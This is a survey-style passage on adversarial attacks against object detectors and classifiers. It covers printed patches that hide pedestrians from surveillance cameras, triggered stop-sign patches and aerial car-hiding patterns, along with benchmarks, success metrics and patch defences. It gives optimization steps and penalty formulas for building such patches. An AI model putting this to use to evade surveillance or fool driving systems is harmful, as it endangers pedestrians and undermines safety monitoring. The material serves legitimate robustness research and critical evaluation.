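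Kumar and Agarwal conclude from the last column that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classifiers to detectors. The table can't support that, because it has no column for noise without a patch. If noise alone lowered Faster R-CNN from 36.88 to 24, the patch would account for about three more points, the same as on clean images, and the two effects would add up. If noise alone lowered it only to 33, the combination would be far more harmful than the two effects added together. Their tests on image classifiers also lack a measurement of noise alone.

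The noise checks for DAG and TrackFlood can't fill this gap. Both used noise too weak for most people to see, while Kumar and Agarwal used noise meant to imitate a poor camera image, which can hurt a detector even without an attack. Their experiment shows that these patches barely affect detectors on clean images, but not whether the patches become more dangerous on noisy ones.

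## Experiments with printed patches and real cameras

Someone trying to evade a surveillance camera usually can't edit its video but can choose what to wear or carry. The light, the distance and the camera then determine the pixel values that reach the detector. Faint changes, such as those made by FGSM and PGD, rarely survive these conditions. If a point on a jacket has a brightness of 200 and a cloud dims the scene by a fifth, the value drops by 40 levels, five times the limit of 8 common in digital attacks. Printers also shift colours, and a distant camera blends neighbouring dots.

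Most physical attacks therefore use a conspicuous adversarial patch, with strong colours on a surface the attacker controls, instead of trying to be invisible. The patch's visibility doesn't matter if only software processes the video, but a guard would notice someone carrying one.

### Hiding a person behind a piece of cardboard

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of their body to hide from YOLOv2. They optimized it on Inria, a collection of pedestrian photographs:

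1. Run YOLOv2 on the photographs to find the people.
2. Paste the current patch, which starts as random pixels, onto the centre of each person. Rotate it by up to 20 degrees and randomly vary its size, brightness and contrast. Add some noise. (This is a form of EOT.)
3. Run the detector again and find the highest objectness score left in each image.
4. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to the patch's pixels, and change them to lower it. The detector's weights stay fixed.
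5. Repeat with more photographs.

The attack can suppress every candidate box by lowering only the highest score at each step. Once the top box's score falls below another's, the next step targets the new highest score.

Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the score for the class "person", and the product of that score and objectness. The table gives the detector's recall at a confidence threshold of 0.4:

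| Patch | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Optimized to lower the class score | 77.58% |
| Optimized to lower class score × objectness | 39.31% |
| Optimized to lower objectness | 26.46% |

The random patch hid about 13% of the people just by covering part of them, so optimization accounts for most, but not all, of the best patch's effect. Lowering the class score worked poorly because it tended to change the label instead of removing the box. One patch optimized on the product of the class and objectness scores ended up looking like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one.

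Thys and colleagues used YOLOv2's own detections on the clean photographs as the correct answers, so recall without a patch is 100% by definition. The count leaves out anyone YOLOv2 missed in those photographs and includes its false alarms as people. The 26.46% is therefore the share of the original detections that remained, which is not quite the same as the share of people detected.

All these percentages come from patches pasted into image files. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a patch printed on cardboard. The film shows that the patch can hide someone from YOLOv2, and they judged that it worked "quite well", but they didn't count how often it succeeded. The person had to hold it in the right place, probably because the patch had always been in the centre of the bounding box during optimization.

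### Printable colours and smooth patterns

Thys and colleagues added two penalties to the objectness score to help the patch survive printing and filming. The non-printability score measures how far each patch pixel p is from the nearest colour c that the printer can produce:

NPS = Σₚ min_c |p − c|.

If a printer could produce only grey levels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.9 would add 0.1 to the score and a pixel of 0.5 would add nothing. The other penalty, total variation, measures how much each pixel differs from the one below it and the one to its right:

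TV = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A pixel of 0.5 with neighbours of 0.8 and 0.9 adds √(0.09 + 0.16), or 0.5.

From a distance, cameras capture smooth patterns better than fine ones. If a patch of 300 by 300 dots appears only 30 pixels wide in the video, each camera pixel blends about 100 dots, and a fine black-and-white checkerboard turns grey. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) address this by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour into flat blocks, called superpixels, throughout the optimization.

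The evidence that these penalties help is mixed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports digital tests on an aerial car detector. Patches optimized without total variation lowered objectness by 33%. A moderate weight on the penalty increased the drop to 81%, but a very high weight made the patch almost uniform in colour and reduced the drop to 47%. Total variation made almost no difference to the superpixel patches of Bagley and colleagues, perhaps because flat blocks are already smooth.

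In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) varied the printability and smoothness penalties for patches against image classifiers. Printability had no systematic effect and smoothness had a modest one. Simulating changes of position and viewing angle during optimization (EOT) mattered far more, since patches made without it almost never worked away from their original view. But these patches existed only in computer reconstructions of real scenes, so the comparison can't show whether printable colours help after printing.

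### From stop signs to moving people

Early physical attacks on detectors mostly targeted stop signs. *ShapeShifter* used them to attack Faster R-CNN. According to Thys and colleagues, Eykholt and colleagues filled a sign's whole red area with a pattern computed on YOLOv2, and it also fooled Faster R-CNN. Every stop sign has the same shape and nearly the same colours, so the attacker knows where each part of the pattern will appear. People differ in size, pose and clothing, and there is no fixed place on them for a patch. Thys and colleagues therefore optimized their patch on photographs of many people instead of transforming a single picture.

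A pattern on clothing also has to work when the fabric folds. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers of adversarial T-shirts simulate wrinkles with thin-plate splines, which shift a set of points in the image and smoothly stretch everything between them. More recent attacks use 3D models to optimize the texture of the clothing itself.

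Movement still causes trouble. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks the pedestrian detectors in roadside cameras, compares its patterns with earlier ones on people in different postures. The table shows how often the detector found them:

| Posture | No attack | AdvTexture | AdvReal | AdvSerial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 100% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Running | 100% | 48.9% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
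| Walking | 100% | 53.3% | 57.4% | 35.6% |
| Swinging arms | 100% | 61.3% | 52.2% | 29.3% |

AdvTexture and AdvSerial would appear equally good in a test on people standing still. On walking people, AdvSerial was clearly better, but the detector still found people wearing it more than a third of the time, which would average about 11 detections per second at 30 frames per second. At a fixed distance of 3 m, the success of every pattern also varied with the camera's viewing angle.

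Making a patch look natural can make it less effective. In digital tests by Yan and colleagues, Thys and colleagues' patch cut YOLOv3's average precision to 13.9%, while a patch with a natural-looking texture cut it only to 34.9%.

### Pedestrian patches at measured distances

TriPatch, the attack by Yan and colleagues, lowers three quantities: the confidence of boxes labelled "person", their overlap with the real person, and the overlap among the most confident boxes. Reducing the overlap among boxes should let more of them survive NMS, as it does in Daedalus, though Yan and colleagues argue that it makes NMS more likely to delete them. The term may still help the attack because it multiplies the overlap by the boxes' confidences, so minimizing it can lower those too. In their digital tests, leaving out any of the three weakened the attack.

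They then printed a patch 24 cm square and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with the person facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. They made 20 attempts at each combination of distance and angle and report high success rates, especially at 1 to 1.5 m and from the front. They describe 1.5 m as a far range for surveillance, but many security cameras are much further away. At 9 m, the patch would appear a sixth as wide as at 1.5 m.

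*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tests distances more relevant to driving. A pedestrian stood facing an approaching vehicle, holding an A4 print against their chest, while a camera on the vehicle filmed them from 20 m down to 0 m. The detector reported the person with more than 0.9 confidence when they held a blank sheet, but missed them when they held the adversarial print. The blank sheet is a useful control because it covers the same part of the body.

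This experiment also compared patches by the longest continuous time the detector missed the person. This measure is more informative than the share of missed frames. Suppose two patches each hide someone in half the frames of a four-second video. The first hides them in every other frame, so a tracker can easily fill the gaps. The second hides them for two seconds without a break, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 m.

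To make such comparisons fair, Bagley and colleagues put life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting and showed each patch on a screen in front of them. Pose, position and lighting therefore stayed the same when the patch changed. They filmed from 2 to 9 m away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. A black screen and a random pattern served as controls.

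The superpixel patches usually lowered the detector's score more than Thys and colleagues' patch did. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but with large, irregular jumps that Bagley and colleagues couldn't fully explain. Patches sometimes worked even at extreme angles. The detector's score for the cut-outs also fell with distance when no patch was present, so a low score at 9 m is not entirely due to the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also reports that a printed patch had less effect at a distance, with a detector's average precision rising from 60% at 0 m to 85% at 9 m.

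Bagley and colleagues also tested real people, and the patches failed in most cases when the person turned or changed position. Their results support the claim that superpixels improve on an older patch under most of the tested conditions, but not their broader conclusion that the patches have strong real-world robustness. The patches were also shown on a screen, which avoids printing faults and never creases, so a paper or fabric version might do worse.

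### A stop sign with a switch

An ordinary patch affects every detector that processes an image of it, which makes it easier to discover. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed patches for stop signs that should do nothing until the attacker supplies a trigger, such as coloured light. Under one colour the detector should miss the sign, and under another it should report a traffic light. Jiang and colleagues optimize the patch using the sum of the losses for both colours and for ordinary light, under which the detector should still recognize the stop sign.

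They printed the patch 50 cm square and lit it with a $17 flashlight from 2.3 m away. Success here requires the right effect under each colour and a correct detection without coloured light:

| Detector | ASR in image files | ASR with print and flashlight |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 85.9% | 45.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% | 48.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 80.3% | 36.7% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the real light didn't match the simulated colours and that its strength was hard to control. The attack also works less well in bright daylight, when the projected colour is harder to see. The overall rate combines two goals with very different results. One succeeded in 96% to 99% of the physical tests and the other in 59% to 69%. According to the results table, hiding the sign was the goal with the higher rate, but the text reverses the two.

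In five further runs on a closed campus road, a small unmanned vehicle drove towards the sign from 15 m away at 5 m/s, so the approach took three seconds. Each effect, counted separately, still occurred in 46% to 88% of cases, depending on the detector and distance. A car at 50 km/h would cover those 15 m in about one second and normally needs a longer distance to stop, so it would have to recognize the sign before reaching the range that Jiang and colleagues tested.

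A traffic cone can also serve as the trigger, but it has to be very close to the sign. Against YOLOv5, the attack hid the sign in 95.5% of cases when the cone was within 5 cm of it and in 51.5% when the cone was 15 to 20 cm away. Beyond 30 cm, the cone had almost no effect. A cone on the ground would rarely be close enough to a sign on a pole. The success rate also fell with the camera's distance, from 95.1% at 2 to 4 m to 50.5% at 8 to 10 m.

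### Cars seen from above

The patch placement that works best in digital images may not work best outdoors. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images. One design was a 119 by 84 cm sheet for the roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, so a driver could park between them.

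When Du and colleagues pasted the patterns into images of a side street, the strips lowered the average objectness score by 81% and the roof sheet by 71%. They then printed both and filmed the street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up. The table shows how much of the normal objectness score remained for cars parked in the sun:

| Car | Sheet on the roof | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
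| Grey | 25% | 43% |
| White | 29% | 75% |

Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on a precise arrangement of car and background, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb. The roof sheet, by contrast, stays on the car and moves with it. This explanation is plausible, but the direct comparison covers only two parked cars. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports strong physical attacks with patterns around the target, so the weak result for these strips doesn't rule out placing patterns there.

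Woo and Lee's table of physical results reprints the figures of Du and colleagues, so their paper is not a second field test. In their new digital tests, the strips again lowered objectness more than the roof sheet did (by 85.5% compared with 72.6%), but the roof sheet lowered mAP slightly more (from 56.2% to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for the strips). Pushing an already low objectness score lower adds to the measured drop in objectness but may hardly affect mAP. The choice of measure may therefore explain part of the reversal between digital and field results.

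The same problem affects a finding about weather. In both studies, patches optimized with simulated rain, snow and fog lowered objectness less than patches optimized without them. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating weather doesn't help the attacker, but by mAP it made all three of their designs more effective.

Du and colleagues also filmed a car park from a drone at 60 m. With the roof sheet, the objectness score fell to 21% of normal for a blue car in the shade, 51% for a grey car in the sun and 75% for a white car in the sun. The white car's result is weak evidence of an attack, because its 25% loss is about half the 51% loss caused by a random pattern added digitally to car roofs in images of the same car park. Nobody filmed a random pattern in the field, so the effect of the design can't be separated from the effect of covering the roof. A lower score also doesn't always mean that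 the detector misses the car. A score of 0.90 that falls to 75% of its value is still 0.67, above the usual threshold of 0.5.

### Patches made for one detector and tried on another

In most of these experiments the attacker had the detector's parameters. Thys and colleagues acknowledge that their patches didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Huang and colleagues introduced T-SEA in 2023 to improve transfer using a single surrogate model. The method varies the training images, the surrogate's internal computations and the patch itself during optimization, to keep the patch from overfitting to that one model.

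Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared it with their own attack, AdvAD. They pasted the patches into COCO images and measured mAP:

| Patch | Optimized on | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | – | 58.9% | 56.9% | 47.0% |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 25.2% | 37.5% | 33.6% |
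| T-SEA | YOLOv5 | 28.2% | 40.1% | 34.4% |
| AdvAD | YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

T-SEA's patch transferred to both detectors it wasn't optimized on, lowering their mAP by 13 to 17 points more than a grey square did. In this test, though, it did slightly worse than the older method it was meant to improve on. AdvAD did better, but only its result on SSD measures transfer, because it was optimized on the other two detectors.

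There is much less evidence that patches transfer after printing. Zhu and colleagues state that AdvAD consistently achieves high success rates in the real world, but they show only example photographs and don't report the number of attempts. Bagley and colleagues tried their patches on other detectors in the laboratory and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". In image files, one of these patches had cut average precision to 22% on YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, and to 69% on Faster R-CNN. If other researchers also leave out failed transfer tests, published results will make physical attacks on unknown detectors look easier than they are.

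### What staged filming can establish

If a detector misses a person with a printed patch on video but detects the same person with a blank or random sheet, that is good evidence that the patch can work when filmed by a real camera. Filming can also show which of two patches works better under the same conditions. Because researchers choose the distance, pose and lighting, these tests can't measure how often an attack would succeed in ordinary use.

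Yuan and Zhang tested how distance and viewing angle affect printed patches designed to fool an image classifier. They attached the patches to seven objects, including traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each. The patches fooled the classifier in 45% of the photographs. From less than 1 m away, they worked in 63% of nearly frontal views but in only 0.2% of views from more than 45 degrees to the side. Between 1 and 3 m, however, they worked in 67% of views from such steep angles, so no single rule about angle fits these results.

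Digital tests usually simulate a printed patch by warping an image of it to fit the view and pasting it in. This method predicted 60% success for the close, steep views where the printed patches almost never worked. It underestimated success in other views, so its overall prediction of 52% was close to the true 45%. The overall figure can therefore be close even when the prediction is far off at the distance and angle that matter to an attacker.

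To test detectors, Yuan and Zhang used computer reconstructions of real scenes instead of printed patches. In 28 driving scenes with roadside signs, the patches' effect on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR depended on the direction of camera movement, and the two detectors were vulnerable in different views. Yuan and Zhang subtracted the cases in which the detector missed the sign even without a patch, a step that many filmed demonstrations omit.

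Large frame counts can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Du and colleagues analysed 4,699 frames of patched cars in the side street, but at 25 frames per second that is about three minutes of video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the evidence comes from a few cars on one street. A missed detection would not necessarily cause an accident either, because a complete driving system may also use lidar or radar, which Yuan and Zhang left out of their tests.

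## Benchmarks and how they count success

A benchmark fixes the inputs, the permitted changes, the attacks and the scoring so that researchers can compare results from different groups. The best-known benchmark for image classifiers is RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. Its main CIFAR-10 ranking allows the attacker to change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The limit is 4 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

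RobustBench also standardises the attack by using AutoAttack. Researchers who test their own defence choose the loss, step size and number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack removes most of these choices by running four attacks with standard settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients, so it can succeed against a defence that only makes the gradients useless.

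An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right. One attack fools it on 30 of them, and another fools it on 25, including 10 that the first did not. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 65% under the second, but only 50% when both are run on every image. RobustBench also generally excludes models that give randomized answers or block gradients, since a standard attack can fail on those models even when they aren't robust.

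### Image attacks without access to the model

AutoAttack needs the model itself. For transfer attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran dozens of published methods under common rules. They used 1,000 photographs and a pixel limit of 16, prepared most of the attacks on a ResNet-50, and tested them on that surrogate, seven other ordinary classifiers and five defences. These are some of the success rates:

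| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ViT (a transformer) | Adversarially trained model | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 31.9% | 41.9% | 52.7% |
| AI-FGTM | 99.7% | 13.2% | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% |

I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps. It almost always fools the surrogate but rarely the transformer. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step follows a running sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from points near the current image, and MEF looks for a region where the loss stays high even if the image changes a little. OPS gathers gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies. All these refinements keep the attack from relying on quirks of one model.

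AI-FGTM came out after VMI-FGSM but does much worse. Wang and colleagues found several such cases and blame unfair comparisons, in which authors test a new attack only against weak or unrelated older ones.

In the column for the adversarially trained model, I-FGSM appears to fool this defended model five times as often as it fools the undefended transformer, and much stronger attacks hardly improve on it. This is probably because the benchmark divides all wrong answers by all altered images, including images that the model would have mislabelled anyway. If the defended model gets 38% of the clean photographs wrong, an attack that does nothing scores about 38%.

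Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better at them than adapted untargeted methods. But in their table of attacks that transform the image, the best method designed for targeted attacks averaged 41.3%, while L2T, an untargeted method that learns which image transformations to combine, averaged 56.6%.

### Text: same code, different limits

For text, the TextAttack library provides shared code for searches, edits and constraints, so two groups can run the same version of TextFooler. But users can still set their own constraints, and these largely determine the attack success rate. For example, TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter constraints, had a low success rate.

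Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, used TextAttack to compare defences against word substitution, with four limits on every attack:

- The sentence vectors of the original and altered texts must have a similarity of at least 0.84.
- Each word has at most 50 candidate substitutes.
- The attack may change at most 30% of the words on AG's News and 10% on IMDB.
- It may use at most 50 queries per word of text, or 2,200 for a news item of 44 words.

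They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows the accuracy of BERT with some of the defences:

| Defence | AG's News, unaltered | AG's News, TextFooler | AG's News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Adding adversarial texts to the training data | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
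| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

FreeLB is adversarial training on slightly altered token vectors. Li and colleagues' own version, FreeLB++, removes the limit on the size of those alterations and takes more steps. It does best against TextFooler on both datasets, but six other defences beat it against BERT-Attack on AG's News.

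The HotFlip experiments suggested that training on altered vectors protects less than training on altered text. On AG's News under TextFooler, ordinary FreeLB, which alters vectors, also protects less than training on altered text, but FreeLB with larger alterations protects more.

How a defence combines its predictions can affect its measured accuracy more than the defence itself does. SAFER classifies randomly altered copies of a text, and its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when Li and colleagues averaged the copies' raw scores, but 78.6% when the copies voted, as in the original method. The votes are often nearly unanimous, so replacing one word barely changes the result, and a score-based attack can't identify which replacements help. A hard-label attack wouldn't need that information. Li and colleagues therefore advise researchers to average raw scores when demonstrating that a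 defence works.

A defence also does better when it uses the attacker's synonym list. With that list, SAFER's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, and the accuracy of DNE, which trains on mixtures of synonyms, rose from 28.7% to 44.9%. A defender can't normally know which synonyms an attacker will use, so the lower figures are more realistic.

### Which inputs belong in the denominator

When a model is accurate, the attack success rate (ASR) changes little if it also counts as successes the inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. TextFooler's ASR against undefended BERT on AG's News was 79.6%, which is consistent with excluding those inputs. Including them would give 80.9%.

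Excluding inputs the model misclassified before the attack is usually the better way to measure an attack, but it can make an inaccurate defence look better than it is. On IMDB, TextFooler's attack success rate was 68.2% against DNE and 68.3% against FreeLB, so DNE looks very slightly more robust. But DNE misclassified more unaltered reviews, so its accuracy after the attack was lower, at 28.0% compared with 29.4% for FreeLB.

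For object detectors, the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on what counts as one attempt. If a patch hides one person in each of ten street scenes with five people each, the ASR is 20% when each person is an attempt and 100% when each image is. On video, thirty consecutive frames of the same person can count as thirty attempts or as one. Some benchmarks instead report how far the detector's average score falls.

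### When a detected person counts as missed

The usual test for a match, an IoU of at least 0.5, can also overstate an attack's success. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 50 pixels wide and 200 high, and a patch on their chest makes the detector report only a box of 50 by 90 around the head and shoulders. The smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, so they share 4,500 pixels and together cover 10,000, which gives an IoU of 0.45. Standard scoring records a false detection and a missed person, although the detector has found the person and a car would have reason to brake.

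An adversarial patch can make a detector split one person into several boxes, each overlapping the true box too little to meet the benchmark's threshold. Each one counts as a false detection, so average precision can fall almost to zero even though every pedestrian still has a box.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* proposes a stricter measure, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR):

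PASR = (images where at least one person has no overlapping box) / (images where the detector found anyone before the attack).

The "person" here is a box from the detector's own output on the clean image. Any overlap counts as a failed attack on that person. In the example above, the attack succeeds under standard scoring but not under PASR.

The same paper presents P3A, an attack designed for this measure. Many earlier patches only lower the detector's confidence, which may leave a less accurate box in place of the best one. P3A takes the ten predictions with the highest confidence in each training image and finds the largest value of

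objectness × probability of "person" × IoU with the largest person in the image.

P3A then changes the patch to lower that value. Lowering the IoU alone didn't work, because it fell only to about 0.6 and the detector remained confident. P3A also pads half of the training images to a much larger size, so people take up less of the picture, as they do in photographs from cars.

The table compares FDA with two earlier attacks, T-SEA and P3A, and with a random patch, averaging results over eight datasets. FDA's patch was generated using YOLOv5 and the other two using YOLOv2, so all three are transfer attacks. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of people for whom the detector produces no matching box.

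| Patch | YOLOv3: mAP | YOLOv3: ASR | YOLOv3: PASR | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Faster R-CNN: ASR | Faster R-CNN: PASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| T-SEA | 32.2% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| FDA | 60.1% | 38.9% | 44.8% | 66.0% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| P3A | 16.5% | 67.4% | 50.2% | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. T-SEA is much stronger than FDA on both detectors when judged by mAP, but weaker on both when judged by PASR. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowers mAP by 29 points more than a random patch does, but raises PASR by only 3 points. In another comparison, on the Inria pedestrian photographs with YOLOv4 as the surrogate, replacing T-SEA with P3A raised the ASR from 41% to 55% but lowered PASR from 23% to 17%.

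PASR is stricter about overlap but more lenient about how many people the attack must hide. An image counts as a success if the detector completely misses even one person, however many others it finds. This is why PASR exceeds ASR in several rows of the table. It is also why even a random patch scores 17% to 23%, and a PASR of 26% is hard to interpret without that baseline.

The overlap rule can also be too strict. In a crowd, the box around one pedestrian may touch the edge of another whom the detector has missed entirely, and PASR then counts the second person as found. A box that covers only someone's foot also counts as finding them. PASR also doesn't account for where people are, so a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement counts as much as one in front of the car. The paper defends its rule by citing safety standards, such as a US regulation that requires cars to pass every mandated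 pedestrian-braking test, but those tests check whether the car responds, not whether any box touches the pedestrian.

In the paper's filmed test with an approaching car, P3A's printed patch hid a person from a small version of YOLOv4 for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 0.3 for T-SEA. But the car was moving at about 7 km/h, and the 2.3 seconds came in the last 4 m before it reached the person. A car at 50 km/h covers 4 m in 0.3 seconds and is already too close to stop. Durations should therefore be reported with the car's speed and its distance from the person.

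### Comparing many detectors

No detection benchmark has an equivalent of AutoAttack that works equally well on every detector design. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) comes closest to RobustBench in approach. Its detection part, DetecBench, covers 61 detectors and measures digital robustness with PGD and BIM (also called I-FGSM). Each detector's score is the lower of its mAP values under the two attacks.

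DetecBench uses generic attacks because methods designed for one type of detector may not work on another without changes. DetecBench argues that this is good enough for comparing detectors, even if stronger attacks would lower all the scores. That is true only if generic attacks fall short of the worst case by about the same amount for every design. TOG's results suggest they don't, since SSD resisted hiding better than mislabelling, while YOLOv3 was most vulnerable to hiding. BIM and PGD are also so similar that using both adds little, whereas AutoAttack combines attacks that fail for different reasons.

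Under these attacks, DetecBench finds only a weak link between a detector's ordinary accuracy and its robustness. A few recent designs, including DDQ-DETR and RTMDet, did well on both, but only with large backbones. A benchmark also needs attacks of suitable strength. In the companion tests on image segmentation, almost every model failed completely at a pixel limit of 8, so the results could not be used to rank them.

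The main difficulty in comparing physical attacks is testing every pattern under the same conditions. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this for *PADetBench* using CARLA, a driving simulator. They put patterns from published attacks on simulated cars and people and rendered 7,200 images per attack, using the same set of weather conditions, distances, camera angles and places each time. They then ran 48 detectors on these images and on clean and randomly patterned versions.

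Their ASR is a relative fall in the detector's score:

ASR = 1 − (score under attack / score on clean images).

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to precision for this score because one minus recall is the share of real objects that the detector misses. If recall falls from 0.95 to 0.76, the ASR is 20%. This suits hiding attacks, but an appearing attack that makes the detector report many nonexistent pedestrians could leave recall unchanged and score zero. The problem with the box around the head and shoulders also affects recall. Because the formula compares totals, an object that the detector finds only with the pattern cancels out one that the pattern hides.

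Averaged over the attacks, recall fell by up to 50% on vehicles, depending on the detector, and by less than 20% on people. Lian and colleagues suggest that attacks on vehicles do better because their designers optimize a pattern for the whole three-dimensional surface, while most attacks on people use a flat patch. Among the vehicle attacks, one called ACTIVE cut recall by more than 70% against some detectors, while others never reached 20%.

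Most of these patterns were made to attack older detectors, so PADetBench mainly measures how well attacks transfer. A detector may do well because it differs from those older ones, and an attacker with access to its parameters might still defeat it. RTMDet and DDQ stood out for their robustness both here and in DetecBench, where the attacker had full access. Agreement between two such different tests is better evidence than either ranking alone. The simulator can align the sun and the camera exactly, but it can't show how a particular printer or piece of cloth would change a pattern.

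### Eleven defences against patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares 11 defences on 11 detectors using 13 patch attacks. Its dataset, APDE, contains 94 patches, each applied to 1,000 images. Some of the attacks are variants of the same method, with three versions of T-SEA and two of AdvTexture. Only eight of the 13 attacks cover all 11 detectors.

Most of the defences try to find the patch and black it out before the detector runs. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. SAC and PAD divide the image into regions and look for the patch among them, and LGS looks for unusually strong changes between neighbouring pixels. NutNet uses a network that can reconstruct only ordinary images, and covers the parts it reconstructs badly. The table gives the average precision for people, with the clean-image figures from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial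 Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*:

| Defence | Clean images | Mean under attack | Worst case under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70% | 30.74% | – |
| NutNet | 89.41% | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | 91.41% | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | 92.68% | 75.94% | 46.93% |
| LGS | 86.64% | 71.58% | 29.55% |
| SAC | 92.70% | 60.88% | 20.62% |
| Zmask | 90.99% | 56.71% | 6.43% |

The three best averages are almost identical, but the worst cases differ by up to 15 points. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car or a live camera. In photographs of printed patches, several other defences overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches.

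The improvement from 30.74% to 76.53% probably overstates what NutNet adds. Another table in the paper covers five of the attacks separately, and the undefended scores there average about 52%. Over the same five attacks, the averages for NutNet (76.5%), PAD and SAC are all within half a point of their overall means, so the 30.74% figure seems to leave out some of the weaker patches. NutNet's gain over those five attacks is about 25 points instead of 46.

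Those weaker patches also complicate the paper's conclusion that natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, get past defences more easily. The paper bases this on how little average precision improves when a defence is added. NAPGuard raised it by only 8 points against the dog patch, compared with 43 points against T-SEA. But the dog patch did much less damage to begin with, leaving the undefended detectors at 73.5%. With NAPGuard, average precision was slightly higher under the dog patch (81.3%) than under T-SEA (79.2%). NAPGuard did find far less of the dog patch's area, so on these figures natural-looking patches are harder to find but not more dangerous.

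A defence that locates patches more accurately doesn't always protect the detector better. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, protected the detection of people slightly better overall. A defence can work by covering enough of a patch to break its effect, unless it also covers the person.

Training on more varied patches helped some defences considerably. Retraining SAC on APDE raised average precision under AdvCloak, an attack absent from the training data, from 4.2% to 71.3%. The same retraining raised average precision for Adyolo, which adds a "patch" class to YOLO, only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

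For appearing attacks, unlike hiding attacks, a high average precision for "person" means that the patch is working, because these images contain no people. PAD and NutNet cut the score to zero on all six detectors tested. Adyolo made little difference and raised the score on several detectors, apparently because it also recognized the patch as a person. This test used only one attack, so it provides much weaker evidence about appearing attacks than the main table does about hiding attacks.

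### What adaptive attacks did

The patches in the main table targeted undefended detectors. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows how the defence works. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reused published adaptive attacks on five of the defences, including SAC and NutNet, and designed new ones for the others. For NAPGuard and Adyolo, it added the defence's output to the attacker's loss, so that the patch had to evade both the detector and the defence. For LGS, it rewarded smooth patches without the sharp pixel changes that LGS detects.

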